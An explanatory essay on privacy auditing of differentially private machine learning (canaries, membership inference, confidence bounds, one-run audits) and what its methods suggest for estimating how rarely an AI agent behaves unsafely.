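# What privacy auditing teaches about certifying how rarely an AI model behaves unsafely

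## What does a privacy audit measure, and what would it mean to certify a rare behavior?

Privacy auditing means attacking a trained machine-learning model to find out how much it reveals about its training data. The auditor counts how often the attack succeeds and converts the count into a statistical bound on the leak. Often the developers have already published a mathematical guarantee about the same quantity, which the auditor's bound can contradict. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, used such contradictions to expose programming errors in privacy code that earlier audits would have missed.

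People who build and regulate AI systems would like the same kind of figure for behavior. For example, they might want to know that an agent (a model that acts through tools such as a command line or a payment service) wipes a customer's database in fewer than one run in a million. The reason, according to Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, is scale. If a billion people run agents all day, a failure that happens once in a billion runs will still happen many times. Red-teamers, who search for inputs that make a model misbehave, can show that a failure is possible by finding one, but this does not measure how often it happens.

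Privacy auditing uses attacks to bound leakage, so it looks like a natural template for bounding how often an AI model behaves unsafely. How far the analogy holds depends on what the two bounds mean.

### The privacy guarantee

Differential privacy is a property of a training procedure. Call the procedure M, and give it two neighboring datasets, D and D′, identical except that one training example is present in one of them and missing from the other. Because training involves chance, each dataset leads to a probability distribution over finished models. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbors taken in either order, and for every set S of possible outcomes,

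Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. At ε = 0, with δ also zero, the distributions are identical, so the example has no effect on the outcome probabilities. At ε = 1, including the example can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, and at ε = 8, nearly 3,000 times. δ (delta) is an allowance for outcomes where the ratio may exceed that limit. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, advise keeping δ below one divided by the number of records, because a procedure that published one record at random would satisfy the definition with δ at about that level.

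An old survey technique illustrates the definition. A respondent facing an embarrassing yes-or-no question flips a coin. On heads they answer truthfully; on tails they flip again and say "yes" for heads or "no" for tails. Their answer is true three times in four, so a "yes" is three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no, and ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) uses the example to warn against reading ε as a direct measure of harm. If the question had 3,790 possible answers (the number of available emoji) instead of two, the same 75% chance of a truthful answer would correspond to an ε of about 9.3.

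For an attacker the definition has a very concrete consequence. Membership inference means guessing from a trained model whether a given example was in its training data. The attacker's true positive rate is the probability of answering "member" when the example was there, and the false positive rate is the probability of answering "member" when it was not. Now let S be the set of all finished models on which the attacker would answer "member". The left side of the definition becomes the true positive rate, the probability on the right becomes the false positive rate, and so

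true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

With ε = 1, an attacker who accepts a 1% false positive rate can identify at most about 2.7% of members (plus δ). With ε = 2, the limit is 7.4%. With ε = 8, the right side exceeds 100%, so the inequality rules out nothing unless the false positive rate is below about one in 3,000. At one in 100,000, the limit is 3%. Wasserman and Zhou (2008), in *A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy*, proved the version without δ. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) showed that constraints of this kind on an attacker's two error rates are equivalent to the definition of differential privacy. The guarantee therefore covers every possible attacker, and a single attacker who beats the inequality by more than luck can explain is enough to falsify it.

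Ordinary training does not satisfy the definition. The usual remedy is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), as Abadi and colleagues formulated it. Standard training takes a random batch of examples, computes a gradient for each (the change to the model's parameters that would fit that example better), and moves the parameters by the average. DP-SGD also clips each example's gradient, shrinking any that is longer than a fixed threshold, to limit how much one example can influence each step. It then adds random Gaussian noise in proportion to that threshold to hide the remaining influence. A method called a privacy accountant totals the privacy loss over all the steps.

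The total ε depends on the method used to add up the privacy loss across steps, as well as on the training itself. For one configuration with 10,000 steps, Abadi and colleagues proved ε ≈ 1.26, while the best earlier general theorem gave 9.34 for the same procedure. A proven ε is an upper bound, so the real loss may be much lower.

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, trained a language model with one billion parameters at Google under such a guarantee, with ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. This weakened the model considerably, and it performs about as well as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. The guarantee applies to a single sequence of 1,024 tokens (word fragments). Two copies of the same sequence count as separate units, and a document could enter the training mixture up to seven times, so a text that occurs repeatedly has weaker protection than the values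 of ε and δ suggest.

A proof about an algorithm does not cover the code that implements it. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) examined 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations that undermined the stated guarantees, so auditing is useful in practice even where a theorem exists.

### The rate of a rare failure

Turning the claim "this agent almost never deletes data" into a failure rate requires specifying four things. The first is the event, such as the agent running commands that destroy files outside its task. The second is the distribution of inputs, meaning which requests the agent receives and how often. The third is the sampling procedure, which covers the model version, its instructions and tools, and how much randomness goes into its answers. The fourth is the grader, which is the person, rule or model that decides whether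 an output counts as the event. The failure rate is the probability that the event occurs when an input comes from that distribution and the model responds under those conditions. The measured rate depends on the grader's decisions, so grader errors will make it differ from the true rate.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, write this as Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], where x is a random input, M is now the model itself, and C is a rule that returns 1 when the output has the unwanted property. Their models always give the same answer to the same input, so the only randomness is in the choice of x. Yang and colleagues instead hold one input fixed and ask how often the model's randomly sampled answers contain the event, which is called the elicitation probability of that input. When both the input and the answer are random, the failure rate is the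 average of the elicitation probabilities over the input distribution.

The input distribution is usually the hardest of the four to specify. Wu and Hilton use artificial distributions that draw each token independently, for example to produce strings of hexadecimal characters. This makes the probability well defined, but people don't write to chatbots that way. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, call the choice of a tractable distribution a key challenge and use a second language model to generate prompts. The resulting probabilities are explicit and reproducible for prompts generated this way, but they may not hold for actual users' requests.

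A tester can't observe a failure rate directly and must infer it from the number of failures in a set of trials. A confidence bound is a limit on the unknown rate, computed by a rule that would give a correct limit in at least a stated share of repeated experiments, commonly 95%. The standard rule for counts is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which contains every rate that a binomial test would not reject given the data.

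The statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives an example in which 4 of 20 sampled items are defective, an observed rate of 20%. A sample of 20 would contain four or fewer defective items only 5% of the time if the true rate were 40.1%, and four or more only 5% of the time if it were 7.1%. The 90% confidence interval therefore runs from 7.1% to 40.1%. A tester who needs only an upper bound can report 40.1% with 95% confidence.

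Statisticians call this interval "exact", but according to *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), it is often wider than necessary to ensure that its coverage never falls below the stated level. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and share one underlying rate. A tester can easily break this assumption by reusing near-identical prompts.

The interval becomes lopsided when events are rare. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applied it to harmful outputs at two settings of temperature, the parameter that controls how random a model's answers are. At one setting, no harmful outputs appeared and the lower limit was trivially zero. At the other, four appeared and the limits rose sharply. A test with no failures therefore can't show whether the true rate is zero or just small, because the upper limit shrinks with more trials but never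 reaches zero.

Privacy auditors also use Clopper-Pearson limits, which they put around an attacker's error rates. They then solve the inequality relating true and false positive rates for the smallest ε compatible with the results, as Nasr and colleagues describe. Privacy auditing and certifying a rare behavior therefore share most of their statistical methods.

### A worst case against an average

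The privacy parameter ε describes the worst case over every pair of neighboring datasets and every set of outcomes, whereas a failure rate is an average over one stated distribution.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two hypothetical attacks with the same average accuracy. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about any given user. The first seriously harms the people it exposes, while the second is practically useless. Average accuracy can mislead for real attacks too. A simple attack that guesses an example was in the training set whenever the model fits it unusually well was right 60% of the time on an image classifier, but it identified no training examples at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

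Failure rates hide the same thing. Suppose a model fails on one run in a thousand. Every prompt might carry a one-in-a-thousand risk, or one prompt in a thousand might fail every time. The rate is the same, but in the second case anyone who learns the bad prompt can produce the failure at will. Wu and Hilton point out that inputs that are very rare in testing can become much more common when conditions change, especially when people look for jailbreaks (prompts built to defeat a model's safeguards). ε doesn't have this weakness, because its definition doesn't include a distribution of datasets or attackers that could shift.

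This difference determines what testing can show. A privacy auditor may choose whatever dataset and example make the attack easiest, since the guarantee must hold for all of them, and a single statistically sound success refutes the claim. Failed attacks, however, don't establish an upper bound on ε, because a better attack may exist. Haney, Pujol and Desfontaines explain in *The search for better empirical privacy metrics* that differential privacy gives an upper bound on the risk, while auditing gives a lower bound. They tested synthetic data generators, which are supposed to produce artificial records that can stand in for real ones. Their attacks succeeded on every combination of dataset and algorithm they tried, including the many that standard software rated safe.

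A single failure found by red-teaming does not refute a claimed failure rate of one in a million, because the input that caused it may occur less often than that. A random sample from the stated distribution can bound the rate from above as well as from below, whereas no number of attacks can bound ε from above. This is an advantage of measuring an average, but it holds only while the test inputs resemble the inputs in use and the grader recognizes failures.

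The tester needs that advantage because most AI systems have no mathematical proof about their behavior. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) explains that in privacy, a proof normally supplies an upper bound on the privacy loss and an audit supplies a lower bound. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, the analysis or the code contains a mistake. Without a proof, testing has to supply both the evidence against a claimed failure rate and the evidence for it.

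Three parts of the auditor's practice might still carry over. The most distinctive is the canary, a marked example that the auditor randomly includes in or leaves out of the training data, so that the auditor can check the attack's guess about whether it was included. The behavioral counterpart would be a failure planted on purpose to see whether the tests detect it. The second is the hypothesis-test bound, which converts a count into a figure with a stated confidence and so provides a definite test that a numerical claim can fail. The third is the comparison of measured with proven privacy loss, which is the auditor's main check on both the attack and the theory. To make the same comparison for behavior, someone would first have to prove a bound on the failure rate.

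## How do canaries turn an attacker's guesses into a bound on privacy loss?

Auditors took the canary from research on memorization. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced it in *The Secret Sharer* (2018) to test whether language models unnecessarily memorize training text. They inserted canaries, artificial sequences with a fixed format such as a stock phrase followed by random digits, into the training data. After training, they computed each canary's *exposure*, which is higher when the model assigns that sequence a higher probability relative to others of the same format. Random digits don't help predict other text, so high exposure is a sign of memorization. They also used this method to test Smart Compose, a Google product trained on billions of sequences.

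Exposure alone gives no bound on ε. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) obtained lower bounds on ε for DP-SGD through data poisoning, adding training examples designed to push a model in a particular direction. Existing attacks barely worked against DP-SGD, or even against ordinary training with clipped gradients, so the paper introduced poisoned examples whose influence survives clipping. The resulting lower bounds were about ten times higher than those from earlier methods and within about a factor of ten of the proven upper bound.

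### One planted example and 200,000 models

*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) is the clearest example of a full audit. It examines Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD that clips the signals inside each layer of the network instead of each example's finished gradient. The method's developers reported 98.9% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, with ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵, which was a large improvement on the state of the art.

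To choose a canary, the auditors first took 25 images that were not in the training set and gave each a wrong label. They trained 1,000 models with each image, plus 1,000 models with none of them. They kept the image that produced the highest bound on ε and added a checkerboard pattern in one corner to make it more distinctive.

They guessed "member" if the model's loss (its error) on the canary was below a threshold. To set the threshold, they trained another 2,000 models, half of them with the canary, and found that 2.64 gave the highest ratio of true positives to false positives. They then threw away all the models from both preliminary steps.

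For the audit, they trained 100,000 new models with the canary and 100,000 without it. The loss fell below 2.64 in 4,922 of the models with the canary (true positives) and in 174 of the models without it (false positives). If ε were 0.21, a false positive rate of 0.174% would allow a true positive rate of at most about 0.216%, or 216 models.

Taken at face value, the two rates imply that ε is at least ln(0.04921 / 0.00174) ≈ 3.34. But raw rates can mislead. An attack with one true positive and no false positives would imply an infinite ε, and a couple of further trials could wipe out the result. So the auditors replaced each rate with its least favorable Clopper-Pearson limit. With a joint error probability below 10⁻¹⁰, the true positive rate was at least 4,491 per 100,000 and the false positive rate at most 274 per 100,000. Solving the inequality for ε gives

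ε ≥ ln[(0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274] = ln 16.4 ≈ 2.80.

Tramèr and colleagues report this as ε > 2.79, more than 13 times the claimed value.

The auditors traced the violation to a mistake in the code. DP-SGD and its variants add noise in proportion to the gradient sensitivity, the most that one example can change a batch's gradient. The training code averaged the loss over each batch of 4,096 images, which shrank every image's signal by that factor before clipping. The developers then also divided the gradient sensitivity by 4,096, so the noise was 4,096 times too small. The developers accepted the analysis and began adding the missing noise, which makes the model considerably less accurate. The auditors knew of two earlier privacy projects with very similar mistakes.

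According to Tramèr and colleagues, 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim of 0.21 with 99% confidence. They trained the rest to establish a bound ten times the claimed value and "to obtain a figure that looks nicer". Refuting a badly wrong claim therefore takes much less computation than measuring the true privacy loss precisely.

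Other auditors vary this recipe slightly. Because the definition of differential privacy holds in both directions, they can also compare true negatives with false negatives and report whichever bound is higher. Some replace the Clopper-Pearson limits with other methods. Nasr and colleagues describe the Katz-log interval, which bounds the ratio of the two rates directly, and a Bayesian method that yields much tighter results in practice. They caution that the Bayesian figure describes where ε probably lies given some prior assumptions, whereas a confidence bound describes how often the procedure would be wrong.

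With any of these choices, the main computational burden is still training a model for every trial. The width of a standard interval shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes four times as many models. *Unleashing the Power of Randomization in Auditing Differentially Private ML* (Pillutla, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) reports that audits usually require thousands to hundreds of thousands of models.

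Putting many canaries into each model could reduce the number of models an auditor has to train, but it weakens the guarantee being tested. If one dataset contains ten canaries and the other none, they differ by ten examples, and a procedure with ε = 1 guarantees only ε = 10 for that pair. The permitted ratio of probabilities rises from 2.7 to about 22,000, which makes a violation very hard to demonstrate.

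Pillutla and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing all the canaries at random from the same distribution and comparing models trained on K canaries with models trained on K − 1. The datasets still differ by one example, but because the canaries are interchangeable, each model provides K tests instead of one. The tests are correlated, so the width of the confidence interval depends on the measured correlation. This method required up to 16 times fewer samples to audit a simple mechanism that adds Gaussian noise.

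### Many canaries in one training run

Steinke and colleagues reduced the number of training runs to one. Their auditor prepares m canaries and flips a fair coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor gives every canary a score, for example the negative of the model's loss on it. The auditor then guesses "included" for the canaries with the highest scores and "excluded" for those with the lowest, and abstains on the rest because their scores carry little information and guessing on them would lower the accuracy. The result of the audit is the number of correct guesses out of the r guesses made.

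A claimed ε limits how likely the auditor is to guess each coin flip correctly. We assume for now that δ = 0. Before looking at the model, the auditor has even odds of being right. Under differential privacy, any given model is at most e^ε times as likely to result with the canary as without it, and vice versa. By Bayes' law, seeing the model can therefore shift the odds to at most e^ε to 1, so each guess has at most an e^ε/(1 + e^ε) chance of being right. For ε = ln 3 this limit is 75%, which matches the coin-flip survey, where an answer was true three times in four.

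Guesses about canaries in the same model are not independent, because all the canaries act on the same parameters. This rules out a plain Clopper-Pearson interval, as Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*. Steinke and colleagues got around the difficulty by proving that the limit holds for each canary even if the auditor already knows the coin flips for the previous ones. Adding the canaries one at a time, they showed that for every number v,

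Pr[at least v correct guesses] ≤ Pr[Binomial(r, e^ε/(1 + e^ε)) ≥ v].

The auditor is no more likely to get at least v guesses right than someone who makes r independent guesses, each with the maximum probability of being right.

Suppose that 90 out of 100 guesses are correct. The odds of a correct guess are then 9 to 1, so the point estimate of ε is ln 9 ≈ 2.2. But some of the correct guesses may be luck. To get a lower bound with 95% confidence, the auditor finds the accuracy at which 90 or more correct guesses would occur 5% of the time. That accuracy is 83.6%, or odds of 5.1 to 1, so the lower bound on ε is ln 5.1 ≈ 1.6.

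The same result can test particular claims about ε. If ε were 1, the accuracy could be at most 73.1%, and fewer than three audits in 100,000 would produce 90 or more correct guesses, so the auditor can reject that claim. If ε were 2, the limit would be 88.1%, and up to about a third of audits could produce that many, so the auditor cannot reject the claim, even though the point value is higher than 2.

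The number of guesses also limits how high the bound can be. Even 100 correct guesses out of 100 yield only ε ≥ 3.5, because an accuracy of 97% would produce a perfect score 5% of the time. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) describes an audit with this problem. The auditors deliberately removed all the noise from an algorithm that was claimed to satisfy ε = 4. All 100 guesses were then correct, but the p-value was 0.168, so the test could not reject the claim. They estimated that detecting such violations would take 2,000 or more canaries, or access to the algorithm's internal values. Steinke and colleagues calculate a lower bound of 3.87 from 10,000 guesses of which 98.2% are correct, the highest average accuracy that ε = 4 allows.

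When δ is greater than zero, a few rare outputs may reveal many coin flips at once, so the theorem adds a term to the right-hand side. This term is at most 2mδ and usually much smaller.

Steinke and colleagues tried the method on an image classifier trained with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. They used 5,000 canaries and let the auditor observe every training step. For proven values of ε of 1, 2, 4 and 8, they obtained lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5, which are consistent with the proofs. The canaries reduced accuracy only slightly. At ε = 8, it was 76%, compared with 78% without an audit. The bounds are looser than those from audits with many training runs, but large models are too expensive to train thousands of times.

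### Designing better canaries

For the CIFAR-10 result, the auditor inserted artificial gradients that were zero everywhere except at one randomly chosen position. These gradients are easy to detect later, but using them requires white-box access, which lets the auditor see and interfere with the training steps. A black-box auditor can only add ordinary training examples and query the finished model. This threat model is more realistic but makes detection much harder, so the choice of examples matters more. Auditors usually choose random images or images with the wrong label.

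Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, optimize the pixels of canary images to make a model's loss on each image low if it trained on that image and high if it did not. In each round, they randomly split the canaries into an included and an excluded half and train a small model on the included half. They compute the metagradient, which describes how changing each pixel would have affected the outcome of the whole training run, and use it to adjust the images. The finished canaries also work on larger models trained with DP-SGD.

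Boglioni and colleagues turned guesses into bounds using both the method of Steinke and colleagues and a later one by Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri. In the later method, the auditor pairs the canaries, randomly includes one of each pair in the training data, and guesses which one it was. With this method and a proven ε of 8 on CIFAR-10, the average bound was 0.73 for optimized canaries, 0.41 for random images and 0.23 for mislabeled ones. When the model had first trained on public images, the bound for optimized canaries reached 1.21. At a proven ε of 1, the optimized canaries largely lost their advantage because the noise hid nearly all traces of any canary. A reviewer suggested the simpler approach of choosing images that produce the largest possible gradients. Boglioni and colleagues found that these did better than their own canaries on CIFAR-10 but worse on two other datasets.

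In one-run audits, canaries can also interfere with each other. If two canaries are similar, training on one also lowers the model's loss on the other, which makes it harder to tell whether the other was included. In *Detectability without Interference*, Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) therefore look for canaries that strongly affect their own scores and barely affect the others' scores. They start with suitable training images and then optimize them, penalizing canaries that the network represents similarly.

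On models trained without differential privacy, the penalty raised the share of included canaries that the attack detected from 11% to 31%, at a false positive rate of 5%. The attack detected 22% of mislabeled images and 15% of metagradient canaries. The new canaries took 1.2 hours to make, and the metagradient ones took 96 to 120. With DP-SGD, however, the new canaries had no clear advantage in detection. At a proven ε of 10, they gave an average bound of 0.98 and the metagradient canaries gave 0.86, a difference well within the variation between runs. At ε = 4, the metagradient canaries were slightly ahead. For auditing private training, the method therefore mainly saves time in making canaries.

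When auditing text generators, the bound depends heavily on which canaries the auditor may insert. Aketi, Ullah and Gade (2026), in *Canaries in the Bank*, audited Private Evolution, a way of generating synthetic text. A server sends out candidate texts, users' devices vote for the ones closest to their private writing, and the server receives only noisy totals. The canary is a user, and to detect whether that user took part, the auditor adds candidates the user would vote for. With real users' reviews and tweets as canaries, the best lower bound was 0.68, against a proven ε of 1.695. With users whose records consisted of random strings, it was 1.11. The higher figure is a better test of the guarantee, which has to cover every possible user, while the lower one is a better guide to the risk for people who write normally.

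### Using the scores instead of yes-or-no guesses

Turning each score into a guess discards information, because a canary that barely passes the cutoff counts as much as one far beyond it. Xiang and colleagues recover some of this information by modeling how the auditor selects which guesses to make. An auditor who guesses only on the most extreme scores should expect higher accuracy than one who guesses on everything, and they use the statistics of ranked values to calculate how much higher. Unlike earlier one-run methods, theirs gives bounds close to the proven values for several standard mechanisms, including the addition of Gaussian noise.

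In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) replace guesses with measurements. At every step of DP-SGD, their white-box auditor measures how far the noisy update points in the direction of a canary's gradient, and the sum of these measurements over the whole run is the canary's score. Because a sum of thousands of noisy terms is approximately Gaussian, the scores of the included canaries should form one bell curve and those of the excluded canaries another. The overlap between the curves determines ε. The auditor estimates the mean and variance of each curve, builds a 95% confidence region around these estimates, and reports the lowest ε in that region.

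On CIFAR-10 with a proven ε of 8, this gave a bound of about 6.7, compared with 4.7 for the paired method and 3.3 for the original one-run method. Agrawal and colleagues tested whether the difference matters in practice by planting three errors in the training code while still claiming ε = 8. An audit detects an error if its bound exceeds 8.

| Training code | True ε | Original one-run method | Paired canaries | Gaussian scores |
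|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.00 | 3.33 | 4.70 | 6.65 |
| Noise set for half the actual clipping threshold | 21.98 | 5.54 | 9.40 | 15.84 |
| Twice as many steps as the noise allows for | 12.12 | 4.32 | 6.65 | 9.78 |
| Twice the stated sampling rate | 18.88 | 5.53 | 9.37 | 16.16 |

The original method missed all three errors, even though the worst one raised ε to nearly 22. The paired method found two, and the Gaussian method found all three. The experiment is a small example of how to test an audit, because the experimenters knew which versions were faulty and could count how many each method caught.

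The improvement depends on the assumption that the scores follow the two bell curves. The Gaussian bound is valid only if they do, whereas the theorem of Steinke and colleagues holds for any algorithm. Agrawal and colleagues support the assumption with a calculation in which the leading error is about 2 × 10⁻⁸, far below their δ of 10⁻⁵, and with plots in which the scores match the predicted curve except at the extremes, where there are few data points. But events with a probability of 10⁻⁵ lie at those extremes, and 5,000 canaries are too few to check them directly. The three planted errors changed the position and width of the curves but not their shape. A bug that changed the shape could make the bound too high or too low.

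### Rules that keep the bound valid

The coin flips are essential because the Bayes argument starts from even odds. If an auditor instead compared documents from the training data with documents published later, an attacker could often tell the two groups apart by their subject matter, without learning anything from the model, and the apparent leak would be an artifact. Some recent audits require no additional training and have to correct for such shifts over time, as Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) note in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*. Random assignment avoids the need for this correction. The auditor can also optimize the canaries without undermining the audit, provided that the optimization is finished before the coins are flipped.

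The auditor must also fix the canary, the threshold and the number of guesses before seeing the data used for the bound. A 95% confidence level describes how often a fixed procedure gives a correct bound. An auditor who tries twenty thresholds and reports the best one is partly selecting for luck, which raises the true error rate above 5%. Tramèr and colleagues avoided this by discarding the models they had used to choose their image and threshold.

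Dorseuil and colleagues found several other audits that appear to report the best threshold without correction. When they reanalyzed earlier audits, the uncorrected bounds exceeded the true limit up to four times as often as the stated confidence level permits. At a nominal 5% error rate, that would mean up to one audit in five. Valid methods gave bounds 5% to 93% smaller than the published ones. The CIFAR-10 figures of 0.7 to 3.5 are affected too, since Steinke and colleagues tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best results. They acknowledged that this should lower the stated confidence, but called it a "minor issue" that common practice ignores. The full version of their paper has a theorem that corrects for it.

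The bias went unnoticed for years because most audits were so loose that even an inflated bound stayed well below the proven one. As the methods improve, this margin shrinks, and the same mistake can make a correct implementation look faulty. A safety tester who tries several sets of prompts and reports only the highest failure rate inflates the result in the same way.

The auditor has two simple remedies. One is to split the data, choosing the threshold on one part and computing the bound on the other, which leaves fewer samples for the bound. The other is to apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error probability by the number of settings tried. This correction works however the settings are related, but it is often stricter than necessary. In the example with 90 correct guesses out of 100, trying ten settings would lower the permitted error probability from 5% to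 0.5% and the lower bound on ε from about 1.6 to about 1.4.

Aketi and colleagues combine both remedies in their audit of Private Evolution. They design the attack using public data, set the threshold on a calibration sample, and compute the bound on a separate sample, with a million trials for each hypothesis. Because they report the highest bound among five canaries, they allow each canary an error probability of 1% instead of 5%. They then divide that 1% among the four rates in the calculation. They treat the eight versions of the attack as separate experiments and do not correct for having tried them all, so each version's bound holds with 95% confidence on its own. To claim the same confidence for the highest bound across all versions, they would have to divide the 5% among forty combinations of attack and canary.

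## Why do audits find less privacy loss than proofs allow, and what does the gap mean?

Most audits of correctly implemented DP-SGD measure less privacy loss than the proof allows, often far less. On CIFAR-10 with a proven ε of 8, the original one-run method gave a lower bound of 3.5 with full access to the training process, and an audit using optimized canary images gave 0.73 without that access.

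A gap like this can have several causes. The proof may be loose, with the true privacy loss well below the proven ε. The attack may be weak, and a better one would find more. The auditor may have seen or controlled less of the training than the guarantee assumes an attacker can. Or the audit may have used too few runs to support a higher figure at the stated confidence. If the proof is loose, the people whose data went into the model have more privacy than it guarantees. Limited access protects them only if real attackers face the same limits, and a weak attack or a small number of runs does not affect anyone's privacy.

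Proofs have been loose in the past. Better accounting has repeatedly lowered the proven ε of DP-SGD without any change to the algorithm. Many researchers expected the true loss to be lower still. Because the leakage they could measure was small, some of them trained language models with a proven ε of 100,000, which guarantees practically nothing. *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) tested this expectation by giving an attacker more and more of the powers that the proof assumes.

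### What the attacker may see and control

Their experiments compare models trained with and without one added example, usually over 1,000 trials.

The weakest attacker adds an ordinary example to an ordinary dataset and can only query the finished model. On CIFAR-10 with a proven ε of 4, this attacker had a true positive rate of 1.7% and a false positive rate of 0.2%, which gave a lower bound on ε of 0.31. Ignoring sampling error, the two rates imply an ε of about 2.1. The drop from 2.1 to 0.31 comes from the confidence limits, which are wide because a rate of 0.2% means only about two false positives in 1,000 trials. Roughly half of the gap between 4 and 0.31 is therefore due to the small sample.

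The number of trials caps the bound, just as the number of guesses does in a one-run audit. Here even an attacker who never guesses wrong yields a bound of only 5.60. A bound of 8 would take about 11,000 trials for each of the two datasets, with every guess correct.

Nasr and colleagues then strengthened the attacker step by step. An example optimized to disturb the model leaked more than an ordinary one. Letting the attacker see every intermediate model as well as the final one helped only slightly. Changing the inserted example at each step helped more. With a proven ε of 2, this raised the bound from 0.25 to 0.37 on a dataset of online shopping records. Inserting a gradient directly, instead of an example from which the trainer computes one, raised the bounds further.

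The strongest attacker also chooses the rest of the dataset and the training settings. It picks examples that the untrained network already labels perfectly and sets the learning rate to zero, so the model never changes and only the added noise obscures the inserted gradient. Nobody would train a model this way, but the guarantee covers it. The audit with this attacker gave a lower bound on ε of 3.6, close to the proven upper bound of 4, so better accounting alone can lower the proven ε only slightly. Any substantially better guarantee needs a different algorithm or a restriction on the attacker.

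The proof assumes such a powerful attacker partly because this makes the math easier. The only known way to analyze DP-SGD on deep networks is to add up the privacy losses of the individual steps, which in effect assumes that the attacker sees every step. For simpler, convex models, theorists can analyze the final model directly and prove a much stronger guarantee. Deep networks may well leak less too when the intermediate steps stay hidden, but nobody has a comparable proof for them.

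In the 2021 experiments, the audit's lower bound on ε stayed below 1 on a standard dataset such as CIFAR-10, although the proven ε was 8 and the attacker could insert gradients and watch every step. Two years later, *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr et al.) reported a bound of about 7.1 on the standard dataset with the same kind of access. Its bounds on shopping records and on images made of random pixels were almost identical, so the gap in 2021 was not due to some protection that ordinary data offered and the artificial dataset had removed.

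Much of the improvement came from the statistics. The usual method converts error rates into ε with an inequality that holds for any private algorithm, while the new one uses the known form of DP-SGD's noise. With Clopper-Pearson limits, the usual conversion gave an ε of 3.6 and the new one gave 5.8. The figure of 7.1 also relies on a Bayesian estimate instead of those limits.

The gap reappeared when the attacker had less access. An attacker who saw every update but could insert only images came close to the proven values up to an ε of about 10 on one network architecture, but fell well short on another. An attacker who inserted one image and saw only the finished model measured an ε of about 1.6 using 2,000 trained models, against a proven limit of 8. Results on other datasets and architectures were lower, and on random pixels the attack detected no privacy loss. Nasr and colleagues could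 not separate the effect of reduced access from that of random batch selection, which makes their conversion less precise.

Language models show a similar gap. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) designed text canaries to audit fine-tuned models. Without inserting gradients or seeing intermediate models, they measured an ε of about 1, while the proven upper bound was 4. The true privacy loss to an attacker with the same access lies between these two figures, and a stronger attack could raise the measured one.

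However, black-box audits are good at exposing a complete failure. When Nasr and colleagues removed the noise from DP-SGD and kept only the clipping, black-box bounds ranged from 23 to 41, close to the maximum of 44 that the sample could support.

### Three leaks that one training run can hide

More access does not remove every limit. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, describe three toy algorithms, each with an infinite ε. A perfect audit would guess every coin flip correctly on all three, but a one-run audit does little or no better than chance, even with the best possible canaries and guesses.

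The *Name and Shame* algorithm picks one record at random and publishes it. The auditor can be certain about that record but learns nothing about the others. If the auditor guesses on 100 records, one guess is certain to be right and the other 99 are coin flips, so the expected accuracy is 50.5%. Abstaining on those 99 would give perfect accuracy, but one correct guess is little evidence of privacy loss, since a random guess is right half the time. Abstaining therefore helps only when the algorithm exposes enough records.

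*XOR* publishes whether a list of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. Differential privacy assumes an attacker who knows every entry except one, and that attacker can work out the missing entry with certainty. In a one-run audit, however, coin flips determine all the entries. An odd total is then equally likely whether a particular entry is zero or one, so each guess is right half the time. Canaries also interfere with one another in DP-SGD, which adds up the gradients of many examples, but XOR is an extreme case.

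*All or Nothing* publishes its entire input with probability p and otherwise publishes nothing. Its ε is infinite for any p above zero, because an output that contains someone's record could not have come from a dataset without it.

Suppose p is one in a thousand and the auditor plants 10,000 canaries. In 999 audits out of 1,000, the output is empty and about half the guesses are right by luck. In the remaining audit, every guess is right. The expected accuracy is

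p × 1 + (1 − p) × ½ = ½ + p/2,

or 50.05%. No attack can do better, because an empty output contains nothing to analyze. Planting more canaries doesn't help either. The algorithm exposes all of them or none, so the 10,000 canaries amount to a single trial of the event that matters.

Only more runs can raise the chance of observing a leak. Ten runs have about a 1% chance of including one, and reaching a 95% chance takes nearly 3,000 runs. Keinan and colleagues note that any audit that runs the algorithm a limited number of times inevitably has this problem. For a large model, each run would mean training it again.

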